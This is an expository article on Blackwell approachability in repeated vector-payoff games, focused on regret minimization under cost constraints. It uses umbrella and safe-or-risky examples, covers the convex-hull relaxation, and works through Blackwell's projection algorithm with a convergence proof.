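# Blackwell approachability under constraints: the cost of projection and the methods that avoid it

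## Repeated games with vector payoffs and Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell approachability is a branch of game theory about repeated games in which each round pays out a vector of several quantities instead of a single score. In each round, an agent and an opponent move simultaneously, and their moves together determine the vector. The opponent may do anything, and often represents an environment that nobody knows how to model. The agent cares about the average of these vectors over many rounds. The question is which regions of space the agent can steer that average into, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell (1956) answered this question for closed convex regions in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*.

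Vector payoffs arise when two aims conflict and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. For example, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, Principato and Stoltz (2025) treat interval forecasting as such a game. The forecaster wants the intervals to contain the outcome often enough, which favours wide intervals, but also wants them to be short.

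Blackwell's theorem comes with an algorithm that, in each round, computes the point of the region nearest to the average payoff so far. This is trivial for a box but can be very hard in the regret problems with side constraints that Bernstein and Shimkin (2015) consider in *Response-Based Approachability with Applications to Generalized No-Regret Problems*. In those problems the region has a complicated shape, although a good response to any given opponent is easy to find. The theorem has two equivalent forms, and in such problems it matters a good deal which one we build on.

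### An umbrella game

A small game illustrates the definitions. Each morning the agent carries an umbrella or leaves it at home, and the opponent decides whether it rains. The payoff has two coordinates, a reward and a cost. The reward is 1 if the agent stays dry and 0 otherwise. The cost is 1 if the agent carries the umbrella on a day without rain and 0 otherwise.

| (reward, cost) | Rain | No rain |
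|---|---|---|
| Carry | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Leave at home | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The agent wants to stay dry on at least three quarters of all days and to carry the umbrella unnecessarily on at most one quarter. The target set S therefore consists of all payoff vectors with reward at least 3/4 and cost at most 1/4. S is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points).

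Players may randomize. A mixed action is a probability distribution over a player's actions, p for the agent and q for the opponent. With two actions each, a single number is enough, so let p be the probability of carrying the umbrella and q the probability of rain. The agent gets wet with probability q(1 − p) and carries for nothing with probability p(1 − q), which makes the expected payoff

r(p, q) = (1 − q(1 − p), p(1 − q)).

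The average payoff is the mean of the payoff vectors received so far. Suppose that in twenty days the agent got soaked eight times and carried the umbrella for nothing seven times. The average payoff is then (0.6, 0.35), which fails both conditions for S. The nearest point of S, (0.75, 0.25), is the projection of the average payoff onto S. The distance between these two points, about 0.18, is the distance from the average payoff to S.

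A set is approachable if the agent has a strategy that forces this distance to zero against every opponent, where a strategy is a rule that chooses the next mixed action from the history of play. In Bernstein and Shimkin's precise definition, for every ε > 0 there is a round N such that, against any opponent strategy, the probability that the distance is at least ε in some round from N on is at most ε. Because N depends on ε but not on the opponent, no opponent can delay convergence by waiting. The randomness in the agent's actions hardly matters in the long run, because replacing each payoff with its expectation over the agent's mixed action shifts the average by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n after n rounds. Proofs usually work with this smoother average.

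### Where the minimax theorem stops

When the payoff is a single number, neither repeating the game nor knowing the opponent's mixed action q in advance increases what the agent can guarantee. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if the agent can secure an expected payoff of c against each q known in advance, then some single mixed action secures c against every q.

With two coordinates, knowing the opponent's mixed action in advance can determine whether the agent can keep the expected payoff in S. If the agent knows the probability of rain, q, it can carry the umbrella with probability p = q. The chance of a soaking and the chance of a pointless carry are then both q(1 − q), which is never more than 1/4, so the expected payoff lies in S. If the agent doesn't know q, no single p is safe, because certain rain requires p of at least 3/4 and certain sunshine requires p of at most 1/4. *Blackwell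 Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a simpler example. The agent picks a number x between 0 and 1, the opponent picks y from the same range, the payoff is the point (x, y), and the target set is the diagonal. An agent that knows y can always reach the diagonal by choosing x = y, but no fixed x reaches it for every y.

Blackwell required only that the average payoff approach the set, and he let the agent react to the opponent's past moves. This ability to react is essential. Katz's *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, a paper from a 1959 doctoral thesis that Blackwell supervised, considers an agent who learns nothing about the opponent's moves. For such an agent, a closed set is approachable only if a single mixed action keeps the expected payoff inside it, whatever the opponent plays. In the umbrella example, an agent who never learned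 what the weather had been could not approach S.

### The theorem and its two conditions

We therefore assume that the agent sees the opponent's action after each round. For a direction u in the payoff space, the support function σ_S(u) is the largest inner product ⟨u, s⟩ over all points s in S, and it measures how far S extends in that direction. All of S lies in the half-space of points x with ⟨u, x⟩ ≤ σ_S(u), and the boundary of this half-space, a supporting hyperplane, touches S. Blackwell's primal condition is that the agent can force the payoff into any such half-space in one round, meaning that for each u there is a p with ⟨u, r(p, q)⟩ ≤ σ_S(u) for all q.

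Taking the inner product with u turns every payoff vector into a number, so each direction u gives an ordinary zero-sum game, called the scalar game for u, and the agent only has to solve that game. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) states the condition in this form and assumes an oracle for solving the game, a subroutine that takes a direction and returns an action that forces the half-space.

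The dual condition requires that for every opponent mixed action q, the agent has some p with r(p, q) in S, and it does not involve directions. A response map is a rule p*(q) that picks one such p for each q. Katz states the condition geometrically, requiring S to intersect every T(q), where T(q) is the set of expected payoffs available to the agent when the opponent plays q.

By Blackwell's theorem, a closed convex set S is approachable if and only if it satisfies the primal condition or, equivalently, the dual condition. According to Abernethy and colleagues, Blackwell's main theorem was the half-space version, and the response version is essentially one of his corollaries.

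In the umbrella game, the dual check took one line, with p*(q) = q, but the primal check is longer. Only directions u = (−α, β) matter, with α and β nonnegative and not both zero, because S is unbounded in all other directions and the condition holds there trivially. The support function is (β − 3α)/4. If the agent carries the umbrella with probability α/(α + β), the scalar payoff is −α²/(α + β) in both rain and sunshine, and the required inequality reduces to (α − β)² ≥ 0. The condition therefore holds, but p depends on the direction. The agent always carries the umbrella when only the reward counts, never carries it when only the cost counts, and tosses a coin when they count equally.

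Abernethy and colleagues give a short argument that the two conditions agree. Suppose every q has a response, and fix a direction u. An agent who knows q can then keep the scalar payoff at or below σ_S(u). Because the payoff is now a single number, the minimax theorem applies, and some p achieves this bound against every q. For the converse, suppose some q₀ has no response. The set T(q₀) is convex and disjoint from S, so a hyperplane separates them, and an opponent who plays q₀ keeps the expected payoff on the side away from S.

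The same opponent shows why a set without responses is also out of reach in the long run. Suppose the agent wants to be dry on at least 80% of days and make a pointless carry on at most 20%, and the opponent chooses the weather by a fair coin. Expected reward minus expected cost is (1 + p)/2 − p/2 = 1/2 for every p, but this stricter target requires a difference of at least 0.6. By the law of large numbers, the average payoff ends up at least about 0.07 away from the target.

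Approachability also depends on what the agent observes of the opponent's moves. An agent who never learns the weather can still force every half-space, because the strategy for each direction uses no information, but it cannot approach S. *A Primal Condition for Approachability with Partial Monitoring* (Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, 2013) studies the intermediate case, where the agent gets only a signal about each round. In that case, the usual half-space condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient for every convex set.

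### A response map is not yet a strategy

Mannor and colleagues write that the dual condition may be simpler to state and check, but that it yields no explicit strategy. It is simpler mostly when the problem comes with a response map, as the umbrella game does. Bernstein and Shimkin even start from the map. They take any rule p*(q) whose payoffs have some desired property and define the target set as the convex hull of the points r(p*(q), q), the smallest convex set that contains them all. Such a set satisfies the dual condition by construction.

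Without a ready-made map, approachability can be hard to check. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Approachability in repeated games*, proved that deciding whether a set is approachable is NP-hard even when the set is a single point, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for all games unless P = NP. Refuting approachability requires finding a direction u and a mixed action q together. The inequalities contain products of these two unknowns, which Mannor and Tsitsiklis use to encode 3-satisfiability, a standard hard problem in logic. They can decide an approximate version by solving linear programs for each direction in a finite grid, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of payoff coordinates.

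The agent cannot play p*(q) directly, because it has to move before seeing anything of the opponent's choice q. Responding to the past, by carrying the umbrella each day with probability equal to the frequency of rain so far, does not work either. Suppose the opponent sends N dry days and then N days of rain. During the dry spell the agent leaves the umbrella at home. Once the rain starts, the frequency climbs only slowly from 0 towards 1/2, and the chance of a soaking on the k-th rainy day is N/(N + k − 1). These chances add up to about 0.69N, so the agent stays dry on only about 65% of the 2N days, and a larger N does not help. Strategies based on responses therefore need something more, such as a fictitious opponent or a calibrated forecast, whereas the primal condition leads directly to Blackwell's projection algorithm.

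For sets that are not convex, only part of the equivalence holds. A closed set that satisfies the primal condition, stated with nearest points, is still approachable, and an approachable set still satisfies the dual condition, but the dual condition no longer implies approachability. Suppose each player picks 0 or 1, the payoff is the sum, and the target set is {1/2, 3/2}. Let p and q be the probabilities that the agent and the opponent pick 1. The agent has a response to every q, namely p = 1/2 − q if q is at most 1/2 and p = 3/2 − q otherwise, so the dual condition holds. But the opponent can answer every p with q = 1 − p, which makes the expected sum 1. By Blackwell's theorem with the roles reversed, the opponent can therefore make the average payoff converge to 1, which is at distance 1/2 from the target set, so the set is not approachable.

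A set is excludable if the opponent can keep the average payoff at least some fixed distance away from it. Every closed convex set is either approachable or excludable, but some other sets are neither. *Weak Approachability* (Vieille, 1992) showed that every set is one or the other under weaker definitions, which let a player choose a strategy for a known number of rounds.

### Regret, and two kinds of expense

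Much of the later interest in approachability comes from regret, a notion that goes back to a 1957 paper by James Hannan. Regret is a benchmark minus the reward that the agent obtained. In the basic version the benchmark is what the best single action would have earned against the same sequence of opponent actions:

regret after T rounds = maxₐ Σₜ r(a, bₜ) − Σₜ r(aₜ, bₜ),

where r is now a scalar reward and aₜ and bₜ are the actions in round t. Say the agent scores each day of the umbrella game as reward minus cost, which gives 1 for the right decision about the umbrella and 0 for the wrong one. Over ten days with seven of rain, always carrying scores 7. An agent who scored 5 has a regret of 2, or 0.2 per day. A strategy has no regret if the regret per round falls to zero or below in the long run, however the opponent plays.

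Bernstein and Shimkin note that Blackwell had turned the no-regret problem into an approachability problem by 1954, before Hannan's paper was in print. One way is to give the payoff vector one coordinate for each fixed action, equal to what that action would have earned in the round minus what the agent earned. The target set is the set of vectors with no positive coordinate. The dual condition holds because the best action against a known q earns at least as much as every fixed action, so no-regret strategies exist.

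How practical such a strategy is to run depends on the number of rounds needed to bring the error below a given level and the computation needed in each round. For Blackwell's algorithm, Lee and colleagues state the bound 2L/√T on the distance after T rounds, where L is the length of the longest payoff vector. In the umbrella game L is √2, so 800 rounds guarantee a distance of at most 0.1, and half that distance takes 3,200. Neither the number of coordinates nor the shape of S appears in the bound, so a target set with an intricate boundary needs no more rounds than a box to guarantee a given distance. Any extra difficulty comes from the computation in each round.

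A method can do well on computation per round and badly on speed of convergence, or the reverse. Mannor and colleagues compare two earlier strategies for agents who see only signals. The first uses calibrated forecasts and works for every approachable closed convex set, but the computation it needs per round grows without limit. The second handles certain polytopes with a fixed amount of computation per round, but its error falls like n^(−1/5), so halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many at a rate of n^(−1/2).

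## Writing a constrained problem as a target set

The umbrella game's target, dry on three quarters of days with pointless carries on at most one quarter, stays the same whatever the weather. This is too lenient in a season with rain on nine days out of ten, when an agent who always carried the umbrella would stay dry every day and carry it pointlessly on only a tenth of days. Regret is a stricter standard because its benchmark depends on what the opponent did. But Blackwell's theorem requires a fixed target set, so we have to express this changing benchmark as a fixed set. There are two standard ways to do this without side constraints, and only one extends to problems with constraints.

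### Two target sets for ordinary regret

Suppose again that the agent scores 1 for the right decision about the umbrella and 0 for the wrong one. If it rained on a fraction q̄ of the days so far, always carrying would have averaged q̄ and never carrying 1 − q̄, so the better of the two would have averaged max(q̄, 1 − q̄). For a general scalar reward u(a, b), the benchmark per round is

u*(q̄) = maxₐ u(a, q̄),

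where q̄ now stands for the frequencies of all the opponent's actions. The order in which the opponent played them makes no difference.

Blackwell's formulation of 1954 relies on this fact. In each round the payoff vector contains the reward and a record of the opponent's action, with a 1 in the coordinate for that action and a 0 in the others. The average payoff is then (Ū, q̄), the average reward together with the opponent's frequencies. The target set is

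S = {(u, q) : u ≥ u*(q)},

the region on or above the graph of u*. For a fixed action a, the reward u(a, q) is linear in q. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so S is convex too. The dual condition also holds, since the best action against q is a response to q. Blackwell's theorem therefore applies.

In the umbrella game a single frequency is enough, so S lies in the plane, above a V-shaped graph whose lowest point is at q = 1/2. Take the ten days from the previous section, with seven days of rain and a score of 5. The average payoff is (0.5, 0.7), which is 0.2 below the V, and this vertical gap is the regret. The distance to S is only about 0.14, because the nearest point of S is (0.6, 0.6), where the frequency of rain is 0.6 instead of the actual 0.7. To get from distance to regret, we need u* to be continuous. In this game u* never changes by more than q does, so the regret is at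 most √2 times the distance.

The other formulation, which Hart and Mas-Colell proposed in 2001, is the vector of regrets from the previous section. Its coordinate for action a averages to

L(a) = u(a, q̄) − Ū,

and its target set, the vectors without a positive coordinate, is called the negative orthant. After the same ten days the regret vector is (0.2, −0.2), with always carrying first. Its projection is (0, −0.2), because projecting onto the orthant just means replacing every positive coordinate with zero. Blackwell's algorithm then becomes a one-line rule called regret matching, which Bernstein and Shimkin (2013), in *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms*, write as

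p(a) = [L(a)]₊ / Σ [L(a′)]₊.

The sum runs over all actions a′, and [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. An agent with average regrets of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 for its three actions would play them with probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 0.

Both formulations give the same guarantee. The largest coordinate of the regret vector is u*(q̄) − Ū, so the regret vector lies in the orthant exactly when Blackwell's pair lies in S. Each L(a) is a linear function of (Ū, q̄), and each condition L(a) ≤ 0 describes a half-space containing S. Hart and Mas-Colell's change of coordinates turns the boundaries of these half-spaces into coordinate planes, which makes the projection trivial. Bernstein and Shimkin note that the projection has no explicit formula in Blackwell's coordinates. The change of coordinates requires a fixed list of actions to compare with, which is no longer available when there is a constraint.

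### Adding a budget

*Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) considers software that decides when to put a computer's processor to sleep. Sleep saves power, but if an interrupt arrives while the processor is asleep, the user has to wait for the processor to wake up. The software should save as much power as possible while keeping the average rate of such delays below a limit.

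In general, each round has a reward u(a, b) and a cost c(a, b). The cost may have several components, and its average has to converge to a closed convex set Γ of allowed values. With a single component, Γ is usually the set of all costs up to some limit. The benchmark is the largest reward that the agent could have earned within the budget, given the opponent's frequencies:

u*(q) = max {u(p, q) : c(p, q) ∈ Γ}.

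The maximum is over mixed actions p because the agent may need to mix a high-reward action with one that uses less of the budget. Computing it requires solving a convex program, which is linear if Γ is a polyhedron. The benchmark is defined only if, for every q, there is at least one p with c(p, q) in Γ.

A strategy attains u* if, with probability 1 against every opponent, the average cost converges to Γ and any shortfall of the average reward below u*(q̄) shrinks to zero. Attaining any other function of q is defined the same way.

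The umbrella game becomes a problem of this kind if we go back to its two original payoffs, with staying dry as the reward, a pointless carry as the cost and 1/4 as the limit. When the probability of rain q is at least 3/4, the agent can always carry the umbrella and u*(q) = 1. For smaller q the budget allows carrying with probability at most 1/(4(1 − q)), which gives

u*(q) = 1 − q + q/(4(1 − q)).

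This function is lowest at q = 1/2, where it equals 3/4, the same number as in the fixed target. The numbers match because, as Mannor and colleagues prove, the lowest value of u* is the highest constant the agent can always secure. The open question is whether the agent can also earn the higher values of u* when the opponent's frequencies are more favourable.

### A game with a safe and a risky action

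The formula for the umbrella game is awkward, so from here on we use a simpler game. The agent plays safe or risky, and the opponent plays 1 or 2.

| (reward, cost) | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Risky | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The average cost may be at most 1/2. This is roughly the processor problem, with sleep as the risky action and an interrupt as the opponent's action 2. (In the real problem an interrupt also reduces the amount of power saved.)

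Let p be the probability of playing risky and q the frequency of 2. The expected reward is p and the expected cost is pq. The agent wants p as large as possible subject to pq ≤ 1/2, so the best permitted mixed action and the benchmark are the same number:

p*(q) = u*(q) = min(1, 1/(2q)).

If the opponent plays 2 at most half the time, the agent can play risky in every round. If the opponent plays 2 more often, the agent has to play risky less often, and against an opponent who always plays 2 it can play risky only half the time.

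Ordinary regret uses an orthant with one coordinate for each comparator, and every fixed action remains a valid comparator throughout. That construction doesn't carry over directly, because "always risky" is a valid comparator here only if the opponent's frequency of 2 ends up at most 1/2. Suppose the opponent plays 2 for a hundred rounds and then 1 for a hundred rounds. "Always risky" exceeds the budget through round 199 and meets it exactly at round 200.

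We could keep "always risky" as a comparator regardless, but then the agent would have to earn a reward of 1 even against an opponent who always plays 2, which would use twice the budget. Or we could keep only the comparators that meet the budget against every opponent, those with p ≤ 1/2. That problem fits into an orthant, but the benchmark drops to 1/2 for every q, and the agent can match it by tossing a coin in each round.

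The difficulty comes from the product pq. The pairs p = 1, q = 1/2 and p = 1/2, q = 1 both meet the budget, but their midpoint, p = q = 3/4, gives a cost of 9/16, which exceeds it, so the set of permitted pairs is not convex. For a similar reason, Mannor and colleagues doubt that the problem reduces to online convex optimization, a standard framework in which the learner picks points from the same convex set in every round. Here, the opponent's actions affect what the agent may do.

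Blackwell's pair extends more easily. We add the average cost C̄ as a coordinate, so that the average payoff becomes (Ū, C̄, q̄), and take as the target all (u, c, q) with u ≥ u*(q) and c ≤ 1/2. This set satisfies the dual condition, with p*(q) as the response map, but it isn't convex. It contains (1, 0, 0) and (1/2, 1/2, 1) but not their midpoint (3/4, 1/4, 1/2), because u*(1/2) = 1. The dual condition does not guarantee approachability when the set isn't convex, and the agent cannot approach this one.

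### The benchmark is out of reach

The opponent can defeat any strategy in two phases. It first plays 2 for a long time. During this phase every risky round adds 1 to both the total reward and the total cost, so the two averages are equal. The benchmark at q = 1 requires a reward of at least 1/2 and the budget allows a cost of at most 1/2, so an agent that meets its goal must have both averages near 1/2. The opponent then plays 1 for equally many rounds. The agent can now play risky at no cost, but it earns at most 1 per round, so its average reward at the end is at most about

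(1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4.

Over the two phases together, the opponent played 2 half the time, and u*(1/2) = 1, so the agent ends up 1/4 short. With a hundred rounds in each phase, it has earned at most about 150. Always playing risky would have earned 200 at an average cost of exactly 1/2.

An agent that anticipated the switch could escape by playing risky throughout the first phase. Its average cost would be 1 at the halfway point, and the zero-cost rounds afterwards would bring it down to 1/2. To prevent this, the opponent must not fix the switching time in advance. Instead, it plays 2 until the frequency of 2 is at least 1 − ε and the average cost is at most 1/2 + ε, for some small ε. If these conditions are never met together, the opponent keeps playing 2 and the agent violates the budget forever.

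If it does happen, we can bound the reward. In any round, the reward exceeds the cost only if the opponent plays 1, and then by at most 1. The average reward is therefore at most the average cost plus the frequency of 1, a sum of at most 1/2 + 2ε. The opponent now plays 1 for as many rounds as the game has lasted so far. At the end of this phase, the average reward is at most 3/4 + ε, while the benchmark is 1 because the frequency of 2 is at most 1/2. The opponent then goes back to playing 2 and repeats the procedure. Each time, the agent falls short of the benchmark by at least 1/4 − ε, so the shortfall cannot shrink to zero, and no strategy attains u*.

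Mannor and colleagues use the same kind of opponent in a slightly different game. One of the agent's actions always earns 1 but incurs a penalty against one of the opponent's two actions. The opponent plays the penalizing action until the agent has chosen the action that earns 1 in at most three quarters of all rounds, then plays its other action for the same number of rounds. By the end, the agent can have chosen the action that earns 1 in at most 7/8 of the rounds, so its average reward is at most 7/8, while the benchmark is 1. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also state the negative result in a shorter conference paper, *Online Learning with Constraints*.

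Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2014), in *Approachability in Unknown Games*, explain that failures like this occur because the agent has to meet its goal throughout play, but the benchmark can change faster than the average payoff. In our example, the benchmark climbs from 1/2 to 1 during the second phase, while the average reward can climb only from 1/2 to 3/4. After fifty of the hundred free rounds, the benchmark is 0.75 and the average reward is at most 0.67.

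This can happen only if both players influence the cost. If the cost depends only on the agent's action, the set of permitted mixed actions is the same for every q, and u* is a maximum of linear functions, as in ordinary regret. If the cost depends only on the opponent's action, the agent cannot affect it. Some p must meet the limit against each q, so every p does. In both cases u* is convex and the agent can attain it. The limit matters as well. If it were 1 in the worked game, the constraint would have no effect, and always playing risky would attain the benchmark.

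### Settling for the convex hull

Mannor and colleagues therefore replace u* with its lower convex hull, the largest convex function that lies below it. In the worked game, the hull is the straight line 1 − q/2. Since u* is 1 at q = 0 and 1/2 at q = 1, no convex function below u* can exceed the line between these two points. The line also lies below u*. This is obvious for q up to 1/2, and for larger q the inequality 1/(2q) ≥ 1 − q/2 rearranges to (1 − q)² ≥ 0.

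| q | Benchmark u*(q) | Hull 1 − q/2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At q = 1/2 the hull is 3/4, which is the most the agent could earn against the two-phase opponent. The two values also match at other frequencies. Suppose the opponent has played 2 for n rounds, with the agent's average reward at 1/2, and then plays 1 for k rounds. The average reward is then at most (n/2 + k)/(n + k), which equals 1 − q/2 because q = n/(n + k). By choosing when to stop the second phase, the opponent can keep the agent's average reward from exceeding the hull at any q. So in this game, no continuous function that rises above the hull anywhere is attainable.

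The hull's value at q is the lowest weighted average of u*(q₁), u*(q₂) and so on, over all ways of writing q as a weighted average of q₁, q₂ and so on. This is what an agent earns when an opponent divides the game into blocks in the least favourable way, with frequencies qᵢ in block i, and the agent knows these frequencies but has to meet the budget in each block separately. In the worked game, the least favourable division puts all the 2s into one block and all the 1s into another.

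The order of the blocks matters for the opponent. If it plays 1 for a hundred rounds and then 2 for a hundred rounds, an agent that plays risky throughout leaves some of its budget unused in the first half and uses it in the second. Its average cost reaches 1/2 only in the last round and its average reward is 1, so it matches u*. If the 2s come first, the agent has no unused budget from earlier rounds to cover them.

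For any game with one cost and one upper limit on it, Mannor and colleagues use such an ordering to prove that no continuous attainable function rises above the hull anywhere. The opponent orders the blocks by how much extra reward the agent could get from a little more budget, from most to least. An agent that saves budget in an early block then gives up at least as much reward as the savings can earn later. In the worked game, a little more budget earns an equal amount of reward when the opponent plays 2 and none when it plays 1, so the 2s come first.

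With two or more costs, the opponent can no longer rank the blocks by a single number, so the proof fails. The agent can still attain the hull, but the paper leaves open whether it can do better.

### The target set and the general rule

We can now write down a target set that Blackwell's theorem covers. With the average payoff (Ū, C̄, q̄), it is

S = {(u, c, q) : u ≥ 1 − q/2 and c ≤ 1/2}.

Both conditions are linear, so S is convex. The response map is still p*(q) = min(1, 1/(2q)). Its reward is u*(q), which is at least 1 − q/2, and its cost is min(q, 1/2), which is at most 1/2. S is therefore approachable.

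As in the umbrella game, no single mixed action works against every opponent, because p must be 1 if the opponent always plays 1 and at most 1/2 if the opponent always plays 2.

If the average payoff is at distance d from S, the average cost exceeds 1/2 by at most d, and the average reward falls below 1 − q̄/2 by at most (√5/2)d, or about 1.12d. This factor is larger than 1 because the frequency of 2 at the nearest point of S may again differ from the frequency that occurred.

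Bernstein and Shimkin state the general rule behind this construction, which is that the closed convex hull of the graph of a feasible goal is approachable. A goal assigns to each q a closed set V*(q) of payoff vectors that would satisfy the agent. In a constrained problem, V*(q) is the set of vectors (u, c) with u ≥ u*(q) and c in Γ. The goal is feasible if, for every q, some p has an expected payoff in V*(q). The graph of the goal is the set of all pairs (v, q) with v in V*(q).

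The dual condition holds by construction in the game whose payoff also includes the opponent's action, as it does for the target sets built from a response map in the previous section. The target set is therefore approachable by Blackwell's theorem.

The agent needs to meet the goal at the frequencies that actually occurred, but approaching the graph only brings it close to payoffs that are acceptable at nearby frequencies. That would be of little use if the goal could change abruptly between nearby frequencies. Bernstein and Shimkin show that taking the closed convex hull also makes the goal continuous in the required sense, so a strategy that approaches the hull attains the relaxed goal. For a constrained problem, the relaxation lowers the required reward from u* to the lower convex hull of u*, while the cost must still lie in Γ.

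### What the relaxation gives up

In the worked game, the agent gives up at most 1/4 of a unit of reward per round, and only when the opponent plays 2 about half the time. It is still guaranteed more than the 1/2 it could secure by tossing a coin, unless the opponent always plays 2. The two-phase opponent shows that no strategy can guarantee more.

The loss is harder to accept when the opponent is not adversarial. Suppose it chooses between 1 and 2 by flipping a fair coin in every round. Always playing risky would then earn 1 at an average cost of about 1/2, but earning 3/4 is enough to meet the relaxed target. The target depends only on the frequencies of 1 and 2, so it is the same for this opponent as for one that plays all the 2s first. A strategy may do better against the coin, but approaching S does not guarantee it.

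For goals other than constrained regret, taking the convex hull can weaken the goal more than necessary. In an example from Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, the opponent assigns each of the agent's two actions a payoff between −1 and 1 in every round, and the agent wants its average payoff to be as close to zero as possible. Suppose that both actions have payoff 1 in half the rounds and −1 in the other half. The best achievable distance from zero in any single round is 1. The relaxed goal averages these distances, so it allows an average payoff at distance 1 from zero. But the positive and negative payoffs cancel, so an agent that always plays the same action gets an average of exactly zero. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin in every round never does worse than the relaxed goal in this game, and in this case it does much better. Bernstein and Shimkin likewise advise checking for each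 problem whether the relaxed goal is worth having. For maximizing the ratio of reward to cost, for instance, they find that the general rule gives no meaningful result on its own.

Another way around the impossibility is to weaken the comparator. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) does this in online convex optimization with a K-benchmark, a comparator that must meet the budget over every window of K rounds. Against the two-phase opponent, with windows shorter than the first phase, this rules out "always risky" because some windows contain only costs of 2. The best fixed mixed action that meets the budget in expectation over every window plays risky half the time and earns 1/2. The hull is therefore the more demanding standard against this opponent.

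Accepting the hull can also make computation harder, though the worked game doesn't show this because its hull is a straight line. In the umbrella game with a limit of 1/4 on pointless carries, the hull follows the curve of u* up to q = 3/5 and then a straight line up to q = 1. With more actions and more costs, the hull may have no convenient formula. Mannor and colleagues write that they do not know whether an efficient description of the target set exists. They propose two ways of attaining the hull, Blackwell's projection algorithm and responses to calibrated forecasts, and only the first requires the agent to find nearest points in the set. For the second, the agent computes its response to a given q from the original problem, without using the hull. With linear constraints, this means solving one linear program.

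## Running Blackwell's projection algorithm

Since the target set of the safe-or-risky game is approachable, the agent can use Blackwell's projection algorithm to steer its average payoff toward that set. It only has to remember the average payoff and the number of rounds played.

After n rounds with average payoff r̄ₙ, the agent does the following.

1. Find the projection sₙ of r̄ₙ onto S. If r̄ₙ already lies in S, play any action and go to step 4.
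2. Take the projection direction λₙ = sₙ − r̄ₙ and solve the scalar game, in which the agent maximizes ⟨λₙ, r(p, b)⟩ and the opponent minimizes it.
3. Draw an action from the mixed action p that solves this game, and play it.
4. Observe the payoff r and update the average to r̄ₙ₊₁ = r̄ₙ + (r − r̄ₙ)/(n + 1).

In the first round there is no average yet, and any action will do.

The hyperplane through sₙ perpendicular to λₙ separates S from the average payoff. Every point s of S satisfies ⟨λₙ, s⟩ ≥ ⟨λₙ, sₙ⟩, and we call ⟨λₙ, sₙ⟩ the supporting level. The agent needs a p whose scalar payoff is at least the supporting level against every b. This is the half-space condition for u = −λₙ, with the inequality reversed because u points out of S and λₙ points into it. If S is approachable, such a p exists.

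With finitely many actions, the scalar game is a linear program. The agent chooses the probabilities p(a) and a number v so as to

maximize v subject to Σₐ p(a)⟨λₙ, r(a, b)⟩ ≥ v for every b.

The linear program has one constraint for each pure action of the opponent. Mixed actions need no constraints of their own, because their scalar payoffs are averages of the pure actions' payoffs. As Bernstein and Shimkin note, the dual program yields the opponent's optimal mixed action. The target set S affects the linear program only through λₙ, so a set that is hard to project onto makes step 1 harder to compute but not step 2.

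### One round of the worked game

The payoff vector in the worked game is (u, c, q), where u is the reward, c is the cost, and q is 1 if the opponent played 2 and 0 otherwise. The target set requires u ≥ 1 − q/2 and c ≤ 1/2. Suppose that in 200 rounds the agent played risky 108 times against 2 and 13 times against 1, and played safe 48 times against 2 and 31 times against 1. The average payoff is then (0.605, 0.54, 0.78), so the cost is 0.04 over the limit and the reward is 0.005 below the required 0.61.

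The two conditions involve different coordinates, so we can correct them separately. We lower the cost to 0.50. Adding 0.004 to the reward and 0.002 to q gives the nearest point where u + q/2 = 1. The projection is therefore (0.609, 0.50, 0.782), the direction is (0.004, −0.04, 0.002), and the distance is about 0.040.

Taking inner products with this direction gives the scalar game:

| Scalar payoff | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
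|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.002 |
| Risky | 0.004 | −0.034 |

If the agent plays risky with probability p, it gets 0.004p against 1 and 0.002 − 0.036p against 2. The smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p = 0.05, and the value of the game is 0.0002. The supporting level is

0.004 × 0.609 − 0.04 × 0.50 + 0.002 × 0.782 = −0.016,

so the optimum clears it easily. The agent has a good deal of choice, because the half-space condition only requires 0.002 − 0.036p ≥ −0.016, and every p up to 0.5 satisfies that.

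The next table gives the distance to S after round 201, using the expected payoff for each p. Before the round it was 0.0402.

| Probability of risky | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0383 | 0.0381 |
| 0.5 | 0.0379 | 0.0400 |
| 1 | 0.0376 | 0.0423 |

At p = 0.05 the agent gains about equally in both cases. At p = 0.5 it still gains a little if the opponent plays 2, and it earns far more reward. Always playing the risky action violates the half-space condition, and the distance grows if the opponent plays 2.

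### Why the distance shrinks

Write dₙ for the distance from r̄ₙ to S and ρ for the payoff span, the largest distance between any two payoff vectors. Because sₙ lies in S, the new distance dₙ₊₁ is at most the distance from the new average to the old projection sₙ. Multiplied by n + 1, the vector between these two points is

(n + 1)(r̄ₙ₊₁ − sₙ) = −nλₙ + (r − sₙ),

and squaring its length gives

(n + 1)² dₙ₊₁² ≤ n² dₙ² + |r − sₙ|² − 2n⟨λₙ, r − sₙ⟩.

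The last term is the cross term. By the half-space condition, the inner product in it is at least zero, so we can drop the term. The condition also takes care of the middle term. The vector from r̄ₙ to r is the sum of λₙ and r − sₙ, and since these two have a nonnegative inner product, their sum is at least as long as r − sₙ alone. Hence |r − sₙ| is at most |r − r̄ₙ|, which is at most ρ. What remains is

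(n + 1)² dₙ₊₁² ≤ n² dₙ² + ρ².

The first payoff is at most ρ away from S, because an approachable S contains at least one expected payoff of the game. Adding up the rounds gives n² dₙ² ≤ nρ², or

dₙ ≤ ρ/√n.

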